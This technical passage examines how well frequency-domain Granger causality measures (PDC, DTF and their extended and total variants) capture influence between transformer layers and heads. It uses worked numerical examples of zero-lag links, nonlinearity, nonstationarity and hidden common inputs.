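Suppose that x, y and z are signals from three successive layers, with one value for each token. Signal x retains part of its previous value, while y and z respond to the layer below within the same token:

x(n) = 0.9x(n−1) + w₁(n)

y(n) = 0.8x(n) + w₂(n)

z(n) = 0.5y(n) + w₃(n)

The noise terms are independent with variance 1. The real links are x→y and y→z, so x affects z only through y.

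An ordinary VAR model predicts y(n) only from past values, so it cannot use x(n). It can use x(n−1), from which the best prediction of x(n) is 0.9x(n−1). The fitted coefficient is therefore 0.9 from x to itself, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from x to y, and 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36 from x to z. All the others are zero, because past values of y and z add nothing once the model includes x(n−1).

At zero frequency, the column of Ā(f) for x contains 0.1, −0.72 and −0.36. The squared PDC from x to z is therefore 0.36²/(0.1² + 0.72² + 0.36²) = 0.20, although x has no direct link to z. The PDC from y to z is 0 at every frequency, although that link is real. The DTF correctly shows that x reaches z, but like the PDC, it misses the influence of y on z.

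The error depends on x's memory. If the 0.9 were 0, all lagged coefficients would be zero and PDC would show no links. With memory, x's past serves as a substitute for its present, and the model assigns the whole effect to the past.

The problem does show up in the residuals. The fitted innovations are w₁ for x, 0.8w₁ + w₂ for y, and 0.4w₁ + 0.5w₂ + w₃ for z. The correlation is 0.62 between the innovations of x and y, and 0.54 between those of y and z. With enough data, a test for dependence at the same step would detect these correlations, but it would not show which signal influences which.

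### Adding the present to the model

Faes and Nollo (2010), in *Extended causal modeling to assess Partial Directed Coherence in multiple time series*, showed in three theoretical examples that zero-lag correlations can make PDC misleading. They proposed an extended VAR model with an additional matrix, B(0), for influence within the same step:

x(n) = B(0)x(n) + B(1)x(n−1) + … + B(p)x(n−p) + w(n)

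In this equation, x(n) again lists all the signals, and the noise terms in w(n) are independent of one another. No signal has a zero-lag effect on itself, so the diagonal of B(0) is zero. Extended PDC follows the formula for generalised PDC, but replaces Ā(f) with a matrix that includes the zero-lag coefficients:

B̄(f) = I − B(0) − Σₗ B(l) e^(−i2πfl)

A second version leaves B(0) out of this matrix and measures only delayed influence. It still differs from ordinary PDC because its lagged coefficients come from the extended model. In the example, this version is zero between every pair of signals, since no link between them has a delay.

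B(0) is hard to find. The fitted innovations mix the independent noise terms, and their covariances are symmetric, so many different sets of zero-lag links fit the same recording equally well. In the example, a model in which z drives y with a coefficient of 0.58 and y drives x with a coefficient of 0.49 reproduces the covariances exactly, even though both links point the wrong way.

Faes and colleagues describe two ways to choose among these models. One is to impose an order on the signals, so that later ones cannot affect earlier ones within a step. They tested this on 100 simulations of four signals, each 500 samples long. The estimates were close to the true values when the order was correct. A wrong order produced large errors, but the models still passed the usual checks on the residuals. They conclude that the choice has to come from prior knowledge, such as physical considerations.

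The order in which signals influence one another is often unknown in an EEG, but in a transformer the engineer can read it from the architecture. For each token, a layer's attention heads run first, followed by its feedforward network and then the next layer. Heads in the same layer do not take input from one another, so the coefficients between them should be zero.

With the order known, the analyst can recover the correct model in the example:

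1. Fit an ordinary VAR model, which gives lagged coefficients from x of 0.9, 0.72 and 0.36.
2. Use regression to predict each signal's innovation from those of the earlier signals. This gives 0.8 from x to y, 0.5 from y to z, and 0 from x to z, which are the entries of B(0).
3. Subtract the part of each lagged coefficient that the zero-lag links explain. For y this leaves 0.72 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0, and for z it leaves 0.36 − 0.5 × 0.72 = 0. Only x's own memory of 0.9 remains.

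The squared extended PDC from y to z is then 0.25/1.25 = 0.20 at every frequency, and from x to z it is 0.

If the model is only reading text, shifting the recordings gives the same result. The analyst delays y by one step and z by two, so that each zero-lag link has a lag of one, and then calculates ordinary PDC. The shift fails when the model generates text. In a 12-layer model, it would delay the last layer by 11 steps, but the token that layer helps choose reaches the first layer after one step, so the effect would appear in the data before its cause. The extended model can handle this feedback because it keeps the original timing.

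### The noise that the method still needs

The order of the signals determines the direction of zero-lag links, but their strength has to be estimated from the recordings. This requires each signal to have some variation that the earlier signals do not determine. If y were exactly 0.8x, then 0.5y and 0.4x would be equal, and there would be no way to determine by regression whether z depends on y, x or both. A transformer adds no noise to its activations, so this variation has to come from activations that were not recorded or from effects that the linear model does not capture.

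This remaining variation must also be independent across signals. If something unrecorded affects both y and z at the same token, step 2 counts the shared part as influence from y to z, even when the order is correct.

The other way to find B(0) is to use the distribution of the noise. VAR-LiNGAM, which *Contemporaneous Transmission Networks and Systemic Risk in European Banking* (2026) applies to bank data, requires noise terms that are mutually independent and non-Gaussian. Regressing an effect on its cause then leaves a residual that is independent of the cause. Regressing the cause on the effect leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with the effect but still depends on it, which shows that the direction is wrong. With Gaussian noise, the residual is independent in both directions, so the two can't be distinguished.

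Faes and colleagues tested a related method on simulations with Gaussian noise. It gave large errors, but it also failed the checks on the residuals, which a wrong order does not. Analysts of a transformer do not need this method to find the order, but they could use it to test its assumptions about the noise. If it places a later layer before an earlier one, those assumptions are probably wrong.

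### Total PDC and total DTF

Baccalá and Sameshima (2021), in *Frequency Domain Repercussions of Instantaneous Granger Causality*, take a different approach that needs no extra model. They fit an ordinary VAR model and use the covariance matrix of its innovations, V, to adjust both measures. With the symbols used earlier for the information forms, their definitions are equivalent to:

total PDC from j to i = Āᵢⱼ(f)* [V⁻¹aⱼ(f)]ᵢ / ( aⱼ(f)† V⁻¹ aⱼ(f) )

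total DTF from j to i = Hᵢⱼ(f)* [hᵢ(f)V]ⱼ / ( hᵢ(f) V hᵢ(f)† )

The star denotes the complex conjugate, and the subscript after a square bracket denotes one entry of the vector inside the brackets. The total PDCs from one source add up to 1, as do the total DTFs into one target. If the innovations are uncorrelated, total PDC equals squared generalised PDC, and total DTF equals squared directed coherence.

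In the example, total PDC from x to z is 0, so the false link disappears. But total PDC from y to z is also 0, because its formula multiplies by Ā's entry for that link, which is 0 in the fitted model. Total DTF from y to z is 0 for the corresponding reason. The table compares these versions of PDC at zero frequency.

| Measure | x→y (real link) | y→z (real link) | x→z (no direct link) |
|---|---|---|---|
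| Squared PDC | 0.79 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Squared generalised PDC | 0.76 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Squared information PDC | 0.49 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Total PDC | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared extended PDC, correct order | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0 |

Baccalá and Sameshima's examples show the same limit. In one, two signals are related only through correlated innovations. Their coherence is 0.447 at every frequency, but total PDC and total DTF between them are zero. In another, with three signals, total PDC removes a false link from the first to the third. The link from the second to the third remains because the fitted model also contains a delayed effect between them.

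Total PDC and total DTF are also harder to interpret as shares, because they can be complex or negative. Total PDC from x to y, for example, falls from 0.89 at zero frequency to −0.14 at the highest frequency. *Granger Causality*, a review of the method's use in neuroscience, warns that an older frequency measure of zero-lag causality can also become negative and may then have no clear physical meaning.

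For a transformer, the extended model is a better choice than total PDC. The main advantage of total PDC is that the analyst does not have to specify zero-lag links, but in a transformer the possible directions of those links are already known. Total PDC would also miss any link between layers that acts only within a token.

### Which architectures have a usable time axis

Recurrent networks in which every connection takes one step suit these measures best. Ordinary PDC and the DTF fit their timing, and the direction of influence isn't known in advance because any two groups of units may influence each other. Layered recurrent networks on the usual schedule also have a meaningful time axis, but they need the extended model.

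In transformers, token position can serve as the time axis, again with the extended model. Layer depth cannot serve as the time axis for comparing heads or layers, and looped models yield at most a short time series from their first few loops.

Some newer language models are closer to recurrent networks. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes continuous-thought models, which can reason without choosing a token at each step. They feed the hidden state at one position directly into the next, so the last layer passes a whole vector back to the first instead of a single token. A small change in the last layer can then have a gradual effect on the first, which suits a VAR model better. The layers still run in order within each step, so these models also need the extended version.

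In a transformer that only reads text, we already know the direction of influence between layers, so PDC and the DTF could at most estimate how strong each link is, how many tokens it spans, and at which frequencies it acts.

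## Whether activations are linear and stationary enough

PDC and the DTF summarise a whole recording with one fixed set of linear coefficients. A trained network computes nonlinear functions, and the statistics of its activations change over a text. Least squares still returns coefficients, but *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026) points out that nonzero coefficients mean Granger causality, and zeros its absence, only within a correctly specified VAR model. An analyst therefore needs to know what the coefficients mean when the model is wrong.

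### The average derivative

Suppose that a signal y depends on a signal x through some function f, so that y(n) = f(x(n−1)) + w(n), and that x takes a fresh random value at every step. The least-squares coefficient from x to y is the covariance of x and f(x) divided by the variance of x. If x has a Gaussian distribution, a theorem from 1972 called Stein's lemma gives this ratio a simple form:

coefficient = E[f′(x)]

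Here f′ is the derivative of f, and E is the average over the values that x took. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions* (2018) states the lemma for multiple inputs. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use it to replace trained networks with polynomials.

The ReLU function has a derivative of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so its average derivative is the share of inputs that are positive. For inputs with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the coefficient is 0.5. If the mean drops to −2, only 2.3 per cent of inputs are positive and the coefficient falls to 0.023, although no weight has changed. With noise of variance 1, the squared PDC falls from 0.20 to 0.0005, and the number of samples needed to distinguish the link from zero rises from about 17 to nearly 8,000.

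GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose output dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. For inputs with a mean of −2, Belrose and Rigg's formula for GELU gives an average derivative of −0.025, so the fitted link would have the opposite sign from when the mean is 0.

In the recurrent ReLU networks that Torre and colleagues trained, the fitted coefficients into a unit would be roughly its incoming weights multiplied by the share of steps on which it is active. A unit that is active on 2 per cent of steps would look almost disconnected, however large those weights are. For the same reason, a difference in PDC between news articles and computer code does not show that the network's units are connected differently for each.

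If the inputs are not Gaussian, the fitted coefficient may not equal the average derivative. Suppose f(x) = x² and x follows an exponential distribution with variance 1, shifted to have mean 0, so it has many small negative values and a few large positive ones. The average derivative is 0, but the fitted coefficient is 2.

### Squares, gates and attention

An average derivative can be zero even when the influence is strong, because positive and negative effects cancel. Massaroppe and Baccalá (2018), in *Kernel Methods for Nonlinear Connectivity Detection*, give what they call the simplest possible system whose connectivity linear methods cannot capture:

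x₁(n) = 0.2x₁(n−1) + 0.7x₂(n−1)² + w₁(n)

x₂(n) = 0.6x₂(n−1) + w₂(n)

The innovations are Gaussian with a variance of 1. The squared term has a variance of 2.4, so at each step signal 2 adds more than twice as much variance to signal 1 as the noise does. But the derivative of that term, 1.4x₂, is negative as often as it is positive and averages 0. PDC and the DTF from 2 to 1 are therefore zero for any model order and any amount of data. If signal 2 had a mean of 1 instead, the average derivative would be 1.4 and the link would be easy to find.

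A linear fit can also miss influence that passes through a product of signals. Many recent transformers use gated linear units, in which each output is the product of two numbers computed from the same input. Suppose that y(n) = g(n−1)v(n−1) plus noise, where g and v are independent signals with means of 0. The derivative of y with respect to each signal is the other signal, which averages 0, so both coefficients are zero even though the two signals together determine y apart from the noise. If g has a mean of 0.5, the coefficient from v becomes 0.5 while the one from g stays at 0, so the fit shows the influence of the gated content v but not of the gate g.

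An attention head also multiplies, because the weight it gives each earlier token depends on a product of that token's vector and the current one's. If the weights vary independently of the content, the fitted coefficient at each lag is the average weight at that lag. Suppose a head always copies from the most recent name, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 50 tokens back. Each lag then has a coefficient of 0.02, although the head copies at full strength every time. A VAR model of order 5 would include only five of the fifty lags. It would also miss any module that only determines where the head attends, if that module's effects average out.

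### How linear trained transformers are

Several groups have measured how well linear maps reproduce parts of a transformer. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) fits the best linear map from a feedforward network's input to its output, then calculates how much of the output's variance the map explains on new text. It does this for all twelve blocks of three trained models and concludes that the share explained depends on what a block has learned, not on its architecture. An analyst therefore can't assume that a linear map fits every layer equally well.

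*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports the share of variance that a linear map explains in whole transformer blocks. In GPT-2, the share was about 95 per cent in every block listed. In Mistral 7B, a larger model with 32 blocks, it rose from 17 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the sixteenth and 93 per cent in the last. Replacing that last block with a linear map raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 1.71.

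The linear maps fit less well once their inputs changed. When the researchers replaced several blocks in sequence, each replacement altered the activations that the next block received. After five replacements, the explained share fell from 94 to 60 per cent and perplexity rose by 151. We would expect this from the average-derivative result, since a linear map fitted to one range of inputs describes the network only over that range.

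A linear model could also explain 95 per cent of the variance in the activations and still miss most of what the network needs for its predictions. In the same work, 8 of the 768 directions in the activations accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, but keeping only those 8 raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) compares linear maps with small nonlinear networks as approximations of what a layer does. The relative error was 0.41 for the linear maps and 0.43 for the nonlinear networks, so nonlinearity alone did not help overall. Both process each token separately, so some of the error may come from information that attention brings from other tokens. In the cases with the largest errors, however, substituting the nonlinear networks for the layer changed the model's predictions only about a third as much as substituting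 the linear maps.

Most of these measurements concern influence within one token, which the extended VAR model represents with its zero-lag matrix. They suggest that a linear description of this influence is reasonable for GPT-2 but poor for the early blocks of Mistral 7B. They don't cover influence between tokens, where attention multiplies activations together.

### Statistics that change over a text

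A VAR model also requires the signals to be stationary. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing activations from two language models, recorded as they read samples from the Pile, a large text collection, with artificial signals that were stationary by design. In the real activations, the correlation between positions a given distance apart differed noticeably between early and late positions, while in the artificial signals it was nearly the same everywhere. The number of independent directions needed to describe the activations also grew steadily along the text, but stayed almost constant for the artificial signals.

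If a link's strength changes, a single fit returns an average. Suppose module A drives module B with a coefficient of 0.8 in the first half of every text and not at all in the second half. A single fit gives a coefficient of 0.4 and a squared PDC of 0.14, whereas fitting each half separately would give squared PDCs of 0.39 and 0. If the coefficient were 0.8 in the first half and −0.8 in the second, the single fit would find no link.

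Changes in mean activation can make modules appear to influence each other when they don't. Suppose that two modules never influence each other, but both average +1 in texts about law and −1 in texts about cooking, with independent noise of variance 1. An analyst who pools equal amounts of both kinds of text and fits a model of order 1 gets a coefficient of 1/3 from each module to the other, because each module's past values indicate the kind of text and so help predict the other's next value. The squared PDC at zero frequency is 0.20 in both directions.

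This case is realistic. In five language models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3-8B, *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured correlations between activations at different distances within a text. At long distances the correlation levelled off above zero, at a higher level in deeper layers. The paper traced this remaining correlation to differences in average activation between texts. Shuffling token positions within a text did not remove it.

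Subtracting each text's mean from its signals removes the per-text part, and subtracting the mean at each position over many texts removes average drift. But subtracting a text's mean also removes any real influence that lasts for the whole text. GPT-2 small's window of 1,024 tokens contains only about five cycles at 0.005 cycles per token, the frequency suggested earlier for a text's topic. The slow influence that PDC might reveal is therefore hard to separate from the differences between texts that distort its results.

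### Long memory

Even within a text, activations stay correlated for a long time. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that correlations decayed more slowly in deeper layers. They suggest that deep layers represent abstract properties, such as the subject under discussion, which hold over long stretches of text. They tested this explanation with a small transformer trained on artificial 32-token sentences, built from a tree of hidden symbols. In the layer they examined most closely, correlations fell in steps at the distances where the hidden symbols stopped applying. The persistence of those symbols accounted for 55 to 95 per cent of the measured correlation.

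In the real models, removing a single feature that had stayed active over a long run of tokens lowered the correlations within that run by 3 to 13 per cent. Removing a feature that was active only briefly lowered them by at most 0.7 per cent.

Correlations in hierarchical structures such as language typically follow a power law, and a low-order VAR model cannot reproduce such slow decay. In a model of order 1 with one signal, the correlation shrinks by the same factor at every step, so a correlation of 0.8 at a lag of one token falls to 0.11 at 10 tokens and 0.00001 at 50. If it instead fell as the inverse square root of the lag, starting from the same 0.8, it would still be 0.25 at 10 tokens and 0.11 at 50.

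The missing memory can produce false links as well as poor predictions. Suppose that module y depends on its own value from six tokens ago, and that module x holds a noisy copy of y from five tokens ago:

y(n) = 0.8y(n−6) + w₁(n)

x(n) = y(n−5) + w₂(n)

The only influence between the modules runs from y to x. But a model of order 5 omits y(n−6) and includes a noisy copy of it, x(n−1), so the fit gives a coefficient of 0.59 from x to y. With order 6, this false link disappears.

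A low-order model also has poor frequency resolution. At 0.005 cycles per token, five tokens cover only a fortieth of a cycle, so the contributions of the five lags add up almost exactly as they do at zero frequency. An order-5 model also has no separate coefficients for an influence that acts after 100 or 200 tokens. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* describes alternatives, including models with lagged innovations and state-space models, which carry information forward in a hidden state. Either can represent a slow decay with far fewer coefficients than a high-order VAR model.

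Long correlations do not prove long-lasting influence. In Lubana and colleagues' tests, the 500 preceding tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance in an activation. But their method projects each activation onto the preceding ones, which allows new weights for every token, while a VAR model must use the same weights throughout. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, 500 random vectors would account for 12 per cent of the variance by chance. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that in some physical systems, natural correlations predict the response to small disturbances, but that there is no reason to assume this of transformers. They propose testing whether layers with longer correlations also pass disturbances on over longer distances.

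### How much data the model needs

With one signal for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and an order of 5, every equation has 144 × 5 = 720 coefficients. Each head outputs 64 numbers, and keeping all of them gives 9,216 signals, 46,080 coefficients per equation and about 425 million coefficients in total. At ten samples per coefficient in an equation, the analyst needs 7,200 tokens for the first model and about 461,000 for the second.

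Neither number is large for a language model. But tokens from the same text are not independent evidence about slow influence, so the 97 windows in a recording of 100,000 tokens provide only 97 observations of anything that varies mainly between texts. Extending the order to 200 tokens to include topical influence directly would require 28,800 coefficients per equation, even with one signal per head.

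Near-duplicate directions are a harder problem than the number of coefficients. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that transformer activations typically have condition numbers of 10 million to 100 million. The condition number is the ratio of how much the activations vary in their widest direction to how much they vary in their narrowest. The typical error of a regression coefficient is larger along the narrowest direction than along the widest by the same factor. The researchers stabilized their fits by adding a small penalty on large coefficients. In a VAR model, such a penalty would pull coefficients in narrow directions towards zero, even though the GPT-2 result with 8 directions shows that a network can depend heavily on directions with little variance.

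### What one number per head leaves out

Analysts can avoid most of these coefficients by reducing each head's output to its norm (its length), as Li and colleagues and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did. This discards most of what the head writes and weakens the links that remain. In the earlier example where B equals 0.8 times A's previous value plus noise, A's past explains 39 per cent of the variance in B. If an analyst records only the absolute values of A and B, the share falls to 13 per cent. If A and B are instead vectors of 64 independent numbers, and only one number in A drives one in B, the correlation between their squared lengths is 0.006. An analyst would need about 100,000 tokens to distinguish that correlation from zero, but only about 10 to detect the link using the right pair of numbers.

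Norms can reveal some links that an analysis of the raw signals misses. In Massaroppe and Baccalá's system, the size of signal 2 predicts signal 1, although its signed value does not. A gate that changes how strongly a head writes would also show up in the norm.

The earlier alternative of keeping the few directions in which each head's output varies most preserves signs, but the same GPT-2 result shows that variance is a poor measure of importance. Choosing directions by their effect on later layers would be safer, though it requires the network's weights or interventions.

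### Shorter windows and changing coefficients

EEG researchers often deal with changing statistics by fitting a separate model to each short stretch of a recording. Each stretch must be short enough to be roughly stationary but long enough to estimate the coefficients. A window of 1,024 tokens has only 1.4 samples for each of the 720 coefficients in an equation. With 12 signals and an order of 5, each equation has 60 coefficients, so 600 tokens would give ten samples per coefficient.

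Language models provide better data because an analyst can run a model on 10,000 texts and use only tokens 101 to 150 of each, which gives half a million samples from the same range of positions. This controls for changes that depend on position, such as those Lubana and colleagues found, but not for changes that depend on content, since token 120 may fall in a quotation in one text and in a list in another.

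A time-varying VAR model instead lets the coefficients drift from step to step. Luo and Griffin (2025) report in *Time-varying Parameter Tensor Vector Autoregression* that researchers usually apply such models to fewer than 10 variables, because every coefficient becomes a series of its own. Luo and Griffin write the coefficients as a sum of R products, each combining one factor for the target, one for the source and one for the lag. For N signals and an order of P, this replaces N²P coefficients with (2N + P)R factors. With 144 heads, an order of 5 and R = 10, the count falls from 103,680 to 2,930. They also let only one of the three kinds of factor change over time, which further limits the number of values to estimate.

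Luo and Griffin applied the method to brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The selected models had changing coefficients and over 90 per cent fewer parameters than standard VAR models, and the number of directed connections rose and fell with the story. The method assumes that coefficients drift gradually, which could be a problem for an obvious next subject, a transformer processing the same chapter, because an attention head can switch from one earlier token to another within a single step.

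### Nonlinear Granger methods

Kernel methods extend Granger causality to nonlinear relationships by transforming the signals into a larger set of features, such as squares, and analyzing those features linearly. *Kernel method for nonlinear Granger causality* (2007) introduced a version with a safeguard against fitting noise. With a polynomial kernel, the features are all the products of the inputs up to a chosen degree, and degree 1 is ordinary Granger causality (*Synergy and redundancy in the Granger causal analysis of dynamical networks*, 2014).

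A kernel of degree 2 would include the products that gates and attention compute. But with 720 past values, there are about 260,000 features of degree 1 or 2. The kernel avoids calculating them one by one, but there must still be enough data to determine which of them matter.

Massaroppe and Baccalá transform each signal separately, which keeps the method close to an ordinary VAR model. They simulated their quadratic system and four others 10,000 times each, using 32 to 2,048 samples. Detection improved with longer recordings, and the rate of false links generally stayed near the intended 1 per cent. They describe this as groundwork for kernel versions of PDC and the DTF, which would keep the breakdown by frequency. Because each feature comes from one signal, the method would capture a product of two signals only indirectly, through their sizes.

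Neural networks can learn the nonlinear function without anyone choosing features. Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, define signal j as noncausal for signal i if the function that predicts i does not depend on j's past. They train one network for each target, with a penalty that pushes all the input weights from a source to exactly zero if the source doesn't help the prediction. They tested the method on the Lorenz-96 equations, a nonlinear model of climate. With 1,000 samples, their simpler network ranked a real link above an absent one 99 per cent of the time when the system was mildly chaotic and 92 per cent of the time when it was more chaotic. The method still assumes stationary signals, and its graph doesn't show the frequencies at which one signal influences another.

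In *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, Sultan and Ombao (2025) train a single network for all targets, randomly hiding some input signals during training, and then compare its errors with and without each source. Their test signals influenced one another through the function tanh(|x|), whose average derivative is zero if x is symmetric around zero. With 1,000 time steps, the method separated real from absent links perfectly when one signal drove two others and when two signals drove a third. In a chain of three signals, its score averaged 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, and varied widely between data sets.

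Learning the nonlinear function from recordings may be the only choice for brains, but an engineer studying a trained network already has the function and would be training a second network to imitate it.

### Using the network's own derivatives

Anyone with access to the network can calculate its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in each input changes each output. In a recurrent network where every influence takes one step, the Jacobian from one step to the next can replace the fitted matrix A(1) in the formula for PDC. For Torre and colleagues' networks, this matrix contains a unit's weights if the unit is active and zeros if it is not. The calculation has no sampling error. It also doesn't require the signals to be stationary, because each step has its own Jacobian. No study appears to have tested PDC calculated this way on a trained network.

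The results depend heavily on how the analyst averages the Jacobians over steps. A plain average matches a linear fit to unlimited Gaussian data, so it misses the same effects. Squaring the derivatives before averaging prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. The table compares the plain average with the root mean square, the square root of the average squared derivative.

| Dependence of y on x | Distribution of x | Average derivative | Root mean square |
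|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | Mean 0, variance 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| ReLU(x) | Mean −2, variance 1 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| x² | Mean 0, variance 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x times an independent signal with mean 0 and variance 1 | Any | 0 | 1 |

An analyst can also calculate the squared PDC at each step and average the results. For the squared dependence in the third row, with noise of variance 1, the average is 0.56, while a fitted model gives 0. Mechanistic Validity's product of squared gradient and natural variance is a measure of this type, but without frequencies.

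The DTF is harder to calculate from Jacobians because it adds up routes of every length. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) linearised trained recurrent networks around the points where their activity settles. The linear versions were usable only for predicting one step ahead, because their errors accumulated over many steps. A Jacobian-based DTF should therefore multiply the Jacobians of successive steps instead of raising a single matrix to higher powers. The paper avoids the problem by training a second system alongside the network, which can't be done for a network that is already trained.

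In a transformer, Jacobians also don't capture feedback through generated tokens. If the model always picks the most probable token, a very small change in an activation almost never changes which token it picks, so the derivative through that choice is almost always zero. Measuring this feedback requires an intervention large enough to change the chosen token.

Jacobians handle nonlinearity better than any of the fitted models, but using them loses PDC's clearest advantage, which is that it needs only stored activations. A Jacobian describes how the network would respond to a small intervention, so PDC calculated from it no longer measures prediction.

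### A false link in a linear, stationary system

The wrong links that nonminimum-phase systems can produce appear even when the signals are perfectly linear and stationary. Baccalá and Sameshima demonstrate this with two signals:

x₁(n) = w₁(n) + 2w₁(n−1) + 4w₁(n−2) + w₂(n−1) + 2w₂(n−2)

x₂(n) = w₂(n) + 2w₂(n−2)

The noise terms w₁ and w₂ have variances of 1 and 5 and a covariance of 1. Past values of w₂ enter the equation for x₁, but past values of w₁ do not enter the one for x₂, so the only delayed influence runs from 2 to 1. Baccalá and Sameshima generated 16,384 samples and estimated total PDC with a VAR model, a moving-average model and spectral factorisation. The three estimates agreed closely, and all showed a strong link from 1 to 2.

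This happens because signal 2 responds more strongly to its noise after two steps than immediately. Knowing w₂(n−2) would help predict x₂(n), but the past of x₂ does not reveal it. The prediction error has a variance of 20 using that past alone, compared with 5 if w₂(n−2) were known. Signal 1 contains traces of the same noise, so its past improves the prediction, as the fitted model correctly indicates, even though signal 1 does not drive signal 2.

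Neither more data nor the usual residual checks would help, because the fitted model reproduces the signals' spectra correctly. A module in a language model could behave the same way if it responded weakly to a word at first and strongly two tokens later, once the context had made the meaning clear. Nobody appears to have checked how common such responses are.

If the signals are not Gaussian, their distributions contain information beyond the spectra that can expose the problem. Baccalá and Sameshima point to telecommunications methods that use this information. Telecommunications engineers also have a simpler solution, which is to transmit a sequence already stored in the receiver and calculate the delays by comparing what arrives with what was sent. The equivalent in a trained network is to inject a known disturbance into one module.

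## Shared inputs, mixed signals and exact copying

The false link in that example appeared even though the recording included both signals. False links arise even more easily when a recording omits a source that drives two of its signals, and a network's input text drives every recorded signal.

### One source with two delays

Suppose that a source s takes a fresh random value with variance 1 at every step. It reaches signal x after one step and signal y after two:

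x(n) = s(n−1) + e(n)

y(n) = s(n−2) + u(n)

The noise e has variance 0.25, and u can have any variance. Neither signal influences the other. But if an analyst records only x and y, then x(n−1) helps predict y(n), because both contain s(n−2). Their covariance is 1 and the variance of x is 1.25, so the fitted coefficient from x to y is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The squared PDC and squared DTF are both 0.64/1.64 = 0.39, the same as for a real link of strength 0.8.

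The usual checks cannot show that this link is false. The residuals are uncorrelated over time and with each other, and if the signals are Gaussian, a system with a real link would produce recordings with exactly the same statistics. More data makes the false link more significant. Some researchers repeat the analysis on the reversed recording and accept a link only if its direction also reverses. This link would pass that test, because y comes before x in the reversed recording. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) confirms in simulations that the test cannot rule out a hidden common cause.

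An intervention distinguishes the two cases. Adding 1 to x would raise y by 0.8 one step later if the link were real, but in this system y stays the same. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* contrasts a hidden common cause with a hidden mediator, an unrecorded signal that passes x's influence on to y. With a hidden mediator, changing x changes y, and the only mistake is to read the link as direct.

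The false link in the example depends on the difference in delays. If s reached both signals at the same step, it would only make their innovations correlated. *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence of latent common inputs* (2019) likewise reports that shared noise arriving at the same time creates no false directed link. However, this holds only if the source has no memory. Suppose that s keeps 0.9 of its previous value, still has variance 1, and reaches x and y together, each with its own noise of variance 0.25. A model of order 1 then gives a coefficient of 0.4 in both directions, and a squared PDC of 0.31 at zero frequency. These false links appear because each signal is a noisy copy of s, so the past of both gives a better estimate of s than the past of one.

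### The text and the residual stream

Two attention heads in a transformer could easily produce the first pattern. Suppose one head always copies from the previous token and another from the token before that. A plural noun then affects the first head's output one token later and the second head's output two tokens later. If the analyst records only the heads, PDC shows an arrow from the first head to the second.

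The architecture rules out some of these arrows. When GPT-2 small only reads text, a head can influence only heads in later layers, which excludes 11,088 of the 20,592 ordered pairs. Any arrow drawn for an excluded pair must be false. The number of these false arrows roughly indicates how many to expect among the other 9,504 pairs, but not which ones they are.

Heads also share an input, the residual stream. Li and colleagues call this shared input the dominant artefact in their correlations between heads. They found strong correlations within layers in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, a model with the same number of layers and heads but different training. Heads in the same layer cannot influence one another while the model processes a given text, so shared input must explain these correlations. Li and colleagues remove part of the effect by adjusting for the stream's overall size, but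 say that causal claims still require interventions.

An imperfect record of the source removes only part of a false link. If the analyst in the first example also records s, but with added noise of variance 0.25, the false coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.44. Any single number that summarises the residual stream is at best a noisy record of this kind.

*From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* describes a statistical method for handling hidden sources. It splits the coefficient matrix into a sparse part, which represents direct links, and a low-rank part, which represents a few hidden factors that affect many signals. In a transformer, a head that really influences many others also produces a low-rank pattern, which makes it hard to distinguish from a hidden factor. Two other methods, tsFCI and LPCMCI, can mark a link as possibly due to a hidden cause, but they do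 not recover that cause.

### Recording the whole network

No variable in a trained network has to stay hidden, because researchers can read all of them at once, as McGrath and colleagues point out. If the analyst in the first example records s exactly and uses a model of order 2, the coefficient from x to y drops to 0.

A network's signals are easy to record but hard to model. The token vectors, the outputs of all heads and the outputs of all feedforward networks in GPT-2 small come to 19,200 signals, and a model of them needs about 369 million coefficients for each lag. Large sets of signals also reduce the power of each test. One method, PCMCI, therefore first selects a small set of likely sources for each target. Analysts can also exclude physically impossible links, as researchers do with electrodes inside the heart. In GPT-2 small, excluding these links still leaves each head in the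 last layer with 132 other heads as possible sources.

Some of the signals are also exact combinations of others. If the recording includes both the residual stream and the outputs each layer adds to it, the matrix ZZᵀ in the least-squares formula has no inverse, so the coefficients are not unique. The same happens if the analyst records what a head adds to each of the stream's 768 coordinates, because the head computes only 64 independent numbers. Analysts can avoid this problem by leaving out the redundant signals.

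Near-copies are harder to avoid. Suppose that x does drive y, with y(n) = 0.8x(n−1) + w(n) and noise of variance 1, that x is still a noisy copy of s, and that the analyst records all three signals. The table shows what happens as the copy becomes more exact.

| Variance of the noise in x | Squared PDC from x to y | Squared generalised PDC from x to y | Samples for the coefficient to reach twice its standard error |
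|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.006 | 625 |
| 0.0001 | 0.39 | 0.00006 | 62,500 |

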